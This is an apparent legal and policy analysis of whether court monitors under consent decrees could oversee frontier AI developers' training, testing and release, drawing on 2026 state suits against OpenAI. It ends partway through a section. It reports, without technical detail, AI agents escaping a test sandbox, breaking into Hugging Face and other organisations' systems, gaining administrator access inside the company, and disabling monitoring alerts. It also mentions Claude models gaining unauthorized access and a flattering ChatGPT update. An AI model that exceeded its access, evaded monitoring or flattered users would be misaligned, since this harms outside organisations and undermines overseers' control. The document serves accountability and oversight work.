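# Whether court-supervised monitors could oversee frontier AI developers' safety practices

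## What a court monitor is and what there is to monitor at an AI developer

A court-supervised monitor is an independent person or team that checks, usually over several years, whether an organization is obeying a court order. American judges have used monitors to follow reforms inside police departments, prisons, unions and large companies. No court is known to have appointed one to oversee the safety practices of a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The closest case is the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company. Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor in that case in November 2026, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The monitor's job is to review the proposed sale of users' chats and personal data, not to examine how the company trains and tests its models.

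Whether a monitor could do the larger job became a practical question in 2026, when states began asking judges to change how OpenAI works. An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can sue companies under state consumer protection and nuisance law. Florida's did so in June and asked the court to block OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state suits in October. California followed in November, over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) that escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (EconoTimes, *California Seeks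 Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*). If any of these cases ends with a promise to test or contain models differently, someone will have to check that OpenAI keeps it.

Such promises usually end up in a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce. State courts often call it a consent judgment or a stipulated judgment. An ordinary settlement is a contract, so if one party breaks it, the other generally has to bring a new claim to enforce it. But if a company breaks a consent decree, the judge can hold it in contempt for disobeying a court order and impose fines or other coercion.

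The monitor checks compliance with the decree and reports to the court, to the parties or to both. A "monitorship" is the whole arrangement, including the monitor's appointment, powers, duties, payment and term. When the obligations are technical, a decree can create a technical committee, a panel of experts who check a technology company's compliance. The 2002 antitrust judgment against Microsoft created the best-known one and gave its three software experts access to the company's source code.

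### The life of a monitorship

Court monitoring starts with a lawsuit, and the early stages can be slow. State attorneys general sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, and the trial opened in August 2026. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days later. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change its platforms for teenage users, but it admitted no wrongdoing, which is common in settlements. With no admission and no verdict, there are no findings about what the company did wrong or why, so a monitor can measure its conduct only against the text of the decree.

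A settlement becomes a decree when a judge enters it. On the day of the Meta settlement, the two sides filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) asking Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to do that. At this stage a judge usually reviews whether the terms are fair, lawful and connected to the dispute, but doesn't rewrite them. Entry matters because a federal court doesn't automatically keep the power to enforce a settlement after it dismisses the case, as the US Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994). The parties need an order that contains the terms or preserves the court's authority over them.

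If the decree doesn't name a monitor, the parties then typically propose candidates, check them for conflicts of interest, and ask the judge to appoint or approve one. The company pays the monitor. Once appointed, the monitor writes a work plan that sets out the obligations it will check and in what order, the documents and interviews it will need, and what it will accept as proof of compliance. The parties comment on the plan, and their main dispute over scope often happens at this stage. If the decree requires "adequate" testing, for example, the plan has to define what counts as adequate.

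A monitor inspects by reading records, interviewing staff, visiting sites and running tests, often on a sample of cases. The monitor then drafts a report and usually shows it to the company, so that the company can correct factual errors and claim confidentiality over trade secrets. The final version goes to the parties and, under many decrees, to the court.

If the report describes a violation, the company normally gets a period to correct it. Monitors can rarely order anything themselves, so they depend on the judge for enforcement. If the company refuses to correct the violation or disputes the finding, the government asks the judge to enforce the decree. The judge hears both sides before ruling, which takes time.

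A monitorship ends when its term runs out or when the company persuades the judge that it has complied for long enough. Judges can also extend a decree, and they can modify it when facts or law have changed significantly, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Some monitorships last far longer than planned. Oakland's police department came under court monitoring in 2003 and was still under it twenty years later.

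### Four other overseers

Some arrangements that are called monitors, or do similar work, involve no judge. The table compares the usual form of each type of arrangement, but individual orders, statutes and contracts vary.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who reads its reports | Who can compel a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court-supervised monitor | The judge, usually from names the parties propose | The company | The parties, usually the court, and sometimes the public | The judge, through contempt |
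| Monitor under a prosecutor's agreement | The prosecutors, usually from the company's candidates | The company | The prosecutors and the company | The prosecutors, by extending the agreement or pursuing the charges |
| Assessor under a Federal Trade Commission order | The company, often with the Commission's approval | The company | The Commission and the company | The Commission, by going to court |
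| Statutory auditor | The company, within the statute's rules | The company | Whoever the statute names | The official who enforces the statute |
| Invited evaluator | The company | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The company, and the public if the terms allow | Nobody outside the company |

In a prosecutor's agreement, often a deferred prosecution agreement, the government holds off on criminal charges while a company reforms itself. Even when the case is on a judge's docket, the judge may have almost no part in supervising it. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the public had no right to see the monitor's report on the bank HSBC, because the report played no role in anything the judge had to decide. The threat of criminal charges behind this kind of monitor is severe, but prosecutors alone decide whether to carry it out.

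The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its privacy and data security orders often require a company to hire an outside assessor to certify, commonly every two years, that a compliance program exists and works. The assessor works more like an accountant than an investigator, testing the company's controls against the order, and may rely heavily on information from managers.

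Unlike both of these, a statutory auditor is required even if nobody has accused the company of anything. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. A decree binds only the company that signed it, but it can address that company's particular failings in far more detail.

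Invited evaluators have had the closest look inside frontier developers so far. Charnock and colleagues describe embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. These evaluators have no power to compel a developer. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop."

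Like an embedded evaluator, a court monitor can't stop a developer from doing anything, but the judge overseeing the monitor can. A court decree could also order a developer to host evaluators who would otherwise be there by invitation, and the company could then no longer remove them when it disliked their findings. On paper, this is the best case for a court monitor at an AI company, because the monitor would have access like an embedded evaluator's and a court to enforce it. Whether it would work depends a good deal on what there is for the monitor to inspect.

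### One model, from training run to update

Developers create a frontier model through a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions or more numerical settings, called weights, until the model performs well. They save copies along the way, known as checkpoints. In much of the later training, the model practices tasks such as fixing software or searching for information, often with tools and a computer, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The safety decisions here concern which data and practice tasks to use, what behavior to reward, and how tightly to seal the sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which the model practices. Research leads and engineers make most of these choices, within budgets that executives set. The choices are recorded in configuration files, data filters, training logs and checkpoints. Few of these records are made for outsiders,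 and an engineer may have considered a given choice routine.

Evaluation comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply when they find them. Staff must decide which tests to run, which checkpoint to test, and whether to leave the safeguards on. Someone then has to judge whether the result crosses a threshold in the framework. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. Outside testers take part largely at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to work with them "when available and feasible"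 and Anthropic's to use them "as appropriate." A monitor could check very little against either phrase, since the company itself judges what is feasible or appropriate.

Evaluations produce scores, reports and transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic went back through roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it found three incidents, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The evidence was already in the company's files, so a monitor would have a record to examine, but that record is too large for any team of lawyers to read.

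Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Employees write code with the new model and use it as an agent for research. The company has to decide which systems the agents can reach, what they may do without approval, who or what watches them, and who responds to an alarm. Depending on the company, a senior safety official may sign off, or a research manager may turn on access. The records are access settings, agent logs, alerts and incident reports. There may be no single document recording a decision to deploy the model internally, because its use can spread team by team.

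Release is the decision outsiders know about. Senior leadership decides whether to release a model and with which safeguards, on the advice of safety staff and sometimes with oversight from a board committee. The developer describes its tests and safeguards in a public document called a system card, and its private records should include the sign-off and any objections. A decree could impose a release hold at this point, which would delay the model's release or internal deployment until the developer meets a stated condition, such as completing a set of evaluations.

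After releasing a model, developers retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions, give it new tools and adjust its filters, often without a new name or a new system card. Product teams may make these decisions with much less review than a major release gets. A monitor who reviewed only major releases would have missed OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later wrote that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other test results looked good.

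### Why much of the risk comes before release

By the time a model reaches the public, most of the decisions that shaped it are months old. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release "the last of potentially hundreds of decisions" and argue that a useful record must cover the earlier ones, including which incidents staff classed as minor. One reason is that a company that has spent heavily on a model and planned its launch is under pressure to release it, and will find it hard to take an objection seriously in the final week.

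A model can also be dangerous before it is released. Developers sometimes train and test models without the safeguards that customers get, to learn what the models can do without them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did this with models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed test environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The case is contested, but the broader point doesn't depend on these allegations. Charnock and colleagues also find that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical work and parts of their own AI research. Such a model can damage outside systems or weaken the company's own defenses before any customer uses it.

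Some of this damage is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a chatbot. It can't recall weights that someone has stolen and copied.

Release still matters because some harms appear only once the public has the product. The October suits by the eight states are mostly about what happened to people using ChatGPT, including bad medical advice and failures to discourage suicide. But a monitor whose authority began at release would miss most of the decisions behind those harms, along with every accident in the lab.

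### Five tests for a monitor

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and interrupt the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome." A monitor has only part of this capacity and relies on a judge for the rest. Applying the definition to the sequence above gives five tests.

1. *Can the monitor understand what it is looking at?* It has to be able to tell a sound evaluation from one that would have missed the danger, and to recognize when a routine-looking engineering choice was a safety decision.
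2. *Can it see enough?* System cards and interviews with managers won't do. The evidence is in logs, transcripts, permissions and unreleased models, and the monitor needs to choose what to examine.
3. *Can it keep up?* A yearly inspection may arrive after the company has replaced the model in question, and a change that matters may come in an update nobody announced.
4. *Can it report?* The court needs enough detail to act on. The company has real secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and it also has an interest in calling embarrassing things secret.
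5. *Can it get a correction?* Someone with authority has to be able to order a change, in terms specific enough to enforce, before the model has done the thing the decree was meant to prevent.

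## How an AI developer could come under a decree

The subject of a lawsuit affects what a monitor may examine under a decree that settles it. Most of the state suits against OpenAI in late 2026 are about ChatGPT's effects on its users, but California's is about an accident during testing, which is much more closely related to the decisions a safety monitor would need to see.

### The Hugging Face incident

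In July 2026, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. The company announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on July 21, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

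California cites other incidents, including ones at RubyGems, which hosts software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

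California alleges that in one incident inside OpenAI, experimental agents gained administrator access to critical company systems. Stanciuc reports that these included the system storing OpenAI's passwords and keys. Hugging Face could report its own break-in, but this incident had no outside victim to report it, so a monitor would learn of such a case only from OpenAI's staff or records.

California alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, so the public can't tell how many of the more than 80 losses of control resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were minor.

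OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions or goals. But in October, Boone reports, OpenAI said it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

### The suits and investigations

At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, all in state court. The table covers these cases and one brought by four nonprofits, and shows how closely each relates to the way OpenAI trains and tests models.

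| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main subject | Connection to training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 1 | ChatGPT's safety claims, harm to users, children's data | A later motion would restrict the development of new models |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October 14 | Similar to Florida's | All raise "rogue" agents; Iowa has a separate count on testing them |
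| Texas | Fall | Harmful advice, addictive design for children | Indirect |
| Four nonprofits | November 12 | Catastrophic risk from five companies' models | Would stop new models altogether |
| California | November 16 | Unsafe testing and misleading statements about it | Direct |

California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured users and the public that it tested its models under strict control, but that it actually ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to cars and toys, saying "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026,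 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

According to Stanciuc, the state wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, disgorgement (which would make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct) and $2,500 for each violation. Stanciuc's list doesn't include a monitor, though an injunction could provide for one. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company would keep working with Bonta's office on "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry."

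Florida has come closest to asking for outside oversight. It requested independent guardrails on new models in a September 28 motion for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case is pending. The injunction would also keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Florida argues that OpenAI has admitted it can't regulate its own technology, according to Perry's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). "Independent guardrails" could mean a monitor, a testing organization with power to approve models, or something less demanding. A judge would have to make the phrase much more specific before anyone could obey it.

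The motion was still pending in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after Florida filed the motion and won't resume until it has added safeguards. The pause shows that a developer can accept something like a release hold, at least for a while and on its own terms, though the timing doesn't prove that the motion caused it. Since no court ordered the pause, OpenAI can decide for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

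The eight October suits share the same counsel and contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own court. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively presenting its products as safe while rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. The states also accuse it of breaking a pledge to put more computing power into safety research, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Texas made similar claims about harmful advice and addiction in its own suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

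Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the defendants "have no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, although the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization may qualify by spending its resources to respond to the practice it challenges.

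People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have brought more than a dozen private suits. Most want damages, but some also want changes to the product. Allan Brooks, who alleges that ChatGPT's design harmed him, wants a court to "compel implementation of reasonable safeguards," in the words of Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025). The plaintiffs in at least one suit want a monitor. Matthew and Maria Raine, who sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, asked for quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor. The audits would check product measures such as age verification and parental controls, so even if the Raines won everything they asked for, the monitor would not oversee most of OpenAI's training and internal deployment.

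Investigations could lead to more cases. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October and that the European Union's AI Office has sent both companies requests for information. Attorney General Sunday's office says a coalition of attorneys general is also demanding answers about the July breach (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

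### What a judge can order after a trial

If a state wins at trial, the judge can order what is needed to stop the violation and keep it from happening again. The order has to match what the state proved, so a judge who found that OpenAI had misled the public about its sandboxes couldn't use that finding to redesign the whole company.

California's Unfair Competition Law gives judges broad power within that limit. They may make the orders necessary to prevent an unfair practice, including appointing a receiver, an officer who takes control of property or a business on the court's behalf. Because a monitor doesn't take control of anything, California could argue that a court that can appoint a receiver can also appoint a monitor. OpenAI could reply that the statute mentions receivers but not monitors. California's argument seems stronger the more the monitor's job is limited to checking compliance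 with a specific order.

California's rules on referees, who hear and decide matters for a judge, are a weaker basis. A judge can send a referee any issue in the case if the parties agree, but otherwise only certain tasks, such as examining accounts, settling disputes over evidence or resolving a question of fact that comes up during the case. A referee could decide whether OpenAI must hand over a set of agent logs, but it would be a stretch to use the same rule to put a team inside the company for five years over its objection.

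Florida's deceptive practices statute gives judges unusually broad powers. The state's attorney general can ask a judge to appoint a magistrate or a receiver, or to place reasonable restrictions on a defendant's future conduct. A judge can also order a business reorganized or dissolved. Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the section granting these powers as a basis for the court's jurisdiction. Florida would still need to prove its case and persuade the judge that the restrictions were reasonable.

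Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 53, a federal judge can appoint a special master, an outsider who carries out part of the court's work. The master can perform any duties the parties consent to. Without their consent, the judge can use a master after trial only for matters that the court's own judges can't handle effectively and in time. The appointment order must state the master's duties, any investigative powers, the limits on the master's private conversations with the parties and the judge, and the terms of payment. If a party objects to the master's factual findings, the judge normally decides those facts afresh.

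Federal judges have sometimes imposed monitors on unwilling defendants. One imposed a monitor on Apple in 2013 after finding that the company had conspired to raise e-book prices, and an appeals court refused to remove the monitor in 2015. But in *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), another appeals court ruled that a judge had gone too far by giving a monitor a broad license to investigate the Interior Department over the government's objection. The court relied partly on the separation of powers, an argument that wouldn't help a private company. But it also objected to a judge's appointee acting like an investigator for one side, and OpenAI could raise the same objection in almost any court.

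The Florida case suggests that these federal rules won't govern the state suits. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went before Judge Aileen Cannon in July, as WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports. By September 10 she had sent it back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims, even those based on violations of a federal law. Florida had anticipated this dispute and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims.

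### What the parties can agree to

A company can agree to a decree that requires more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. The leading federal decision is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree that set aside promotions for minority firefighters. The firefighters' union objected that federal civil rights law barred courts from ordering benefits for people who hadn't been victims of discrimination. The Supreme Court held that even if the law limited what a judge could order after a trial, it didn't stop the parties from agreeing to more.

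Under the Court's conditions, a decree must resolve a dispute over which the issuing court has jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the case made in the pleadings (the formal papers in which each side states its position), and further the objectives of the law behind the complaint. The parties also can't agree in a decree to something that the law forbids.

Suppose California's case were in federal court and OpenAI agreed to delay each new model until the company had tested its sandbox and a monitor had confirmed the results. That term would probably pass, since the case is about unsafe testing and the term would make testing safer. An agreement to test every model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon would be harder to justify, because the case is mainly about cyberattacks by escaped agents. California could make this easier by amending its complaint before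 it settled. Since the scope of the case depends partly on what the plaintiff writes, a state that wants a broad decree has reason to describe the company's safety failures broadly in its complaint from the start.

Under *Local No. 93*, a decree also can't impose duties on someone who hasn't consented. OpenAI couldn't sign away the rights of a cloud provider that holds its logs, or oblige an outside testing group to share its methods. Each OpenAI entity the decree is meant to bind would also have to sign. California sued the nonprofit foundation and the main for-profit company. Florida also sued three other OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

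State courts don't have to follow *Local No. 93*, which is about the powers of federal courts. Under California's procedure for stipulated judgments, if the parties to a pending case sign a settlement, the judge can enter judgment on its terms. If the parties ask, the court can also keep authority over them until they have done everything they promised. California's Supreme Court has said that a judge may reject a settlement that is contrary to public policy or rests on a mistake of law. The parties' agreement also can't give a court a kind of power it doesn't otherwise have.

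California's settlement with Sutter Health, a large hospital system, is a good precedent from the same courthouse where the state sued OpenAI. California had sued Sutter, accusing it of using its market power to raise prices. They settled in 2019 just before trial, and the San Francisco court approved the settlement in 2021. Sutter agreed to pay $575 million, change how it contracted with insurers and accept a court-approved compliance monitor for at least ten years. Hospital contracts are easier to check than model training, but the case shows that California courts can run a long corporate monitorship when the company consents.

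The other states would need their own agreements and, usually, their own judgments. Eleven judges could then give OpenAI eleven different sets of instructions for the same models. A joint settlement, much like Meta's with dozens of attorneys general, could avoid this by using the same terms everywhere and a single monitor who reports to all the states. A state that stayed out could still go to trial and ask for different terms.

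### Would the claims support orders about training?

The deception claims are the easiest to make but the hardest to connect to training. If OpenAI said it tested models in secure sandboxes and didn't, it can fix the deception by securing the sandboxes or by no longer saying they are secure. The second fix costs much less but doesn't reduce the danger. A judge could easily order corrections and warnings, but an order about what behavior to reward during training would need further proof, for example that OpenAI can't truthfully sell ChatGPT as safe for teenagers unless it trains the model differently.

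Settlements of deception cases have regulated companies' operations more closely than this. The Federal Trade Commission sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment card details, accusing it of unfair security practices and false promises about security. Wyndham settled in 2015 and agreed to maintain a security program for twenty years, with annual audits. An AI developer could agree to a similar arrangement for sandboxes, logging and monitoring. The comparison is weaker for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, because Wyndham's auditors could use the payment card industry's existing detailed security standards, while much of the testing of frontier models still depends on judgment.

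Claims about children's data bear more directly on training, because developers can use that data to train models. In 2021 the Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app company that it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photos. A court that found OpenAI had unlawfully collected children's conversations could plausibly restrict the use of those conversations in training. A monitor would then need access to training datasets and the records of where they came from. But the monitor would be checking privacy compliance, which wouldn't show whether the resulting model was likely to escape a sandbox.

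Public nuisance fits the Hugging Face incident better. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the dangerous condition. If the condition is a test environment that agents can escape, the court could order OpenAI to secure it, monitor the agents inside and shut down any that get out. The order could also cover internal deployment if California proves that agents used inside the company pose the same threat. To extend it to training, the state would probably need evidence that containment alone isn't enough and that OpenAI's training makes its agents likely to break out.

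California's courts have allowed ambitious nuisance cases. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court cut back the plan to make them pay for cleaning up houses, and told the trial judge to hold a hearing on a suitable receiver for the money. So a nuisance judgment in California can involve an outsider and years of work. But the receiver would have overseen a cleanup fund, which is very different from reviewing a company's research.

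Other courts have been more skeptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, partly because the company didn't control its drugs after selling them. That objection weakens nuisance claims about what users do with ChatGPT, but it is much weaker against California's suit because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

OpenAI can also argue that it has fixed the problem, since courts don't usually abate a danger that has passed. The 80 incidents matter most here, because a pattern makes another escape look likely. Another defense is that judges aren't equipped to regulate AI research. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court agreed that a trial judge could decline to enforce nursing home staffing rules because doing so would mean taking over an agency's work. That reasoning has less force where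 no agency is doing the work, but a judge may still be reluctant to decide when a model is safe enough to train.

Consent therefore seems a much more promising route than a verdict to a decree covering the whole process, from training to release. After a trial, California's strongest case would be for orders about containing and monitoring agents. A consent decree could also cover evaluations, internal deployment and release, as long as the judge accepted that these were connected to the case.

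### Why each side might settle or refuse

OpenAI has good reasons to avoid a trial. The states would be entitled to documents and testimony from its staff, and much of that could become public. A loss could also help the people suing it over deaths and injuries, because courts sometimes let new plaintiffs rely on factual findings already made against a defendant. And the company would have to defend similar cases in many courts at once.

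The size of California's penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total at $2,500 each would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If a judge instead counted each misleading message that reached a customer, a million messages would bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson on appeal after the courts counted large numbers of misleading marketing materials as violations. OpenAI could reasonably accept some oversight to avoid the risk of a very large penalty.

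OpenAI may also decide to fight, because a decree would bind it while its competitors went on training under their own rules. That is a serious objection to a release hold, since a developer delayed by a few months can lose its lead. OpenAI can't safely make a private arrangement for its competitors to slow down too. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of an illegal agreement to slow AI development. OpenAI might also prefer to wait for Congress. Barmann reports that the company supports a comprehensive federal AI bill, which hadn't passed when California sued.

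The states would settle mainly to save time. The Meta case took almost three years to reach trial, and a frontier developer can release several generations of models in that time. Bonta's office has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI through subpoenas. A settlement could give a monitor access within months and include terms the states might never win in court. California has already negotiated safety concessions from OpenAI, during its 2025 review of the company's restructuring.

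But a state that settles early gives up its best chance to learn what went wrong. Without OpenAI's internal records, the state's lawyers would be writing rules for test environments they had never examined, and might accept promises that sounded strict but didn't address the main weakness. The parties could reduce this problem by settling in stages. OpenAI could first agree to preserve its records, report new escapes and let outside experts examine how it contains agents. The parties could then use the experts' findings to negotiate the longer decree, while California kept the option of going to trial.

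## Writing safety obligations that a monitor can check

A monitor couldn't check a promise in a decree between California and OpenAI that OpenAI will develop AI safely. That promise would be the easiest to write, but it includes no test to run, no deadline and no point at which a model stops being safe. If OpenAI reported that it had complied and the monitor disagreed, neither could use the text to prove the other wrong. A judge would also have trouble enforcing the promise, since a court can generally hold a company in contempt only for violating a clear order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order because it commanded a medical laboratory to rebuild its data security to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness," according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

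OpenAI has already made a promise that is hard to check. In the 2025 agreements that let it restructure, California and Delaware required the directors of its for-profit company to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this duty. The company's charter contains the agreed words, but after the Hugging Face attack the critics doubt that the company acts on them. Nobody outside the boardroom can tell what a director considered, and OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security. The same agreements also gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, which anyone with a list of directors can check.

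An enforceable order must specify what the company has to do. Its drafters can require an outcome or a process, set a numerical requirement, or make the company's own safety framework binding.

### Outcomes and processes

To prevent another Hugging Face attack, a decree could require that no agent under test gain access to a computer outside its sandbox. OpenAI's engineers could choose how to prevent escapes, and the monitor would look for them in network logs, incident reports and complaints from other companies. The rule would remain useful as technology changes because it doesn't depend on any particular technology.

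The company could appear to comply by not looking very hard for violations. OpenAI's record under this rule might have looked clean until Hugging Face reported the July attack. The company could also call an escape minor, or argue that the computer involved was part of the sandbox. More fundamentally, an outcome rule applies only after a failure has happened. This may be tolerable for small escapes, which a judge can penalize and the company can learn from, but even one theft of a dangerous model's weights would be a disaster.

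A process rule, which applies earlier, could require an engineer from outside the evaluation team to test the sandbox before each cyber evaluation, and require staff to stop the evaluation if an agent reaches anything outside it. The monitor would check who did the test and when, and could repeat some of the tests. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Under a clear stopping rule, a monitor could have compared the June advice with the logs and shown a violation. The decree could also have required more than a patch before evaluations restarted.

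A company can follow a process without achieving the intended result. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Meta agreed to limit how advertisers could target housing ads. It then built a version of one of its audience tools that ignored traits such as age and sex. An outside audit found that the tool's audiences were still skewed, as researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California note in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). An AI developer could run every required sandbox test but make the tests too easy.

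Process rules also become outdated. A duty to screen agents' written reasoning would lose much of its value if later models did more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific rules can become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, watch closely how developers meet them, and add more specific rules over time.

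A court would find that advice hard to follow, because it depends on a regulator having the staff and discretion to judge a company's practices. A decree can partly follow it by making the company write the details. It could state the goal, give OpenAI 60 days to submit a containment plan, list the questions the plan must cover, and make the plan enforceable once the state approves it. OpenAI's engineers know far more about their sandboxes than the state's lawyers do, so they would probably write a more specific plan than the lawyers could. The state would still need its own experts to spot a weak plan.

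### A number a court could enforce: United States v. Meta

In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused Meta of discriminating in how it delivered housing ads on Facebook. Even if an advertiser targeted everyone in a city, Meta's algorithms might show the ad mostly to one race or sex, because they predicted who would find it relevant. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty then available, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to narrow the disparities, according to the department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

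The settlement left open how well the system had to work. According to a joint letter to the judge, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), the two sides had until mid-December 2022 to negotiate targets. The settlement would last until June 27, 2026 if they agreed; otherwise it would expire at the end of 2022 and the government could resume litigation. They reached a deal in January 2023, after a short extension, and the judge adopted the targets as an order.

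The measure compares each ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting, with more weight for people who see more ads. The actual audience is the people who saw the ad, counted once for each time Meta showed it to them. The variance is the difference between the two. If women make up 55% of the eligible audience but 48% of the actual audience, the variance for sex is 7%, which would meet a 10% limit but not a 5% limit. Meta doesn't store its users' race, so it estimates race and ethnicity from surnames and neighborhoods.

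Meta then had to keep a certain share of its housing ads within each limit. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority, and the results Meta reported for May to August 2024.

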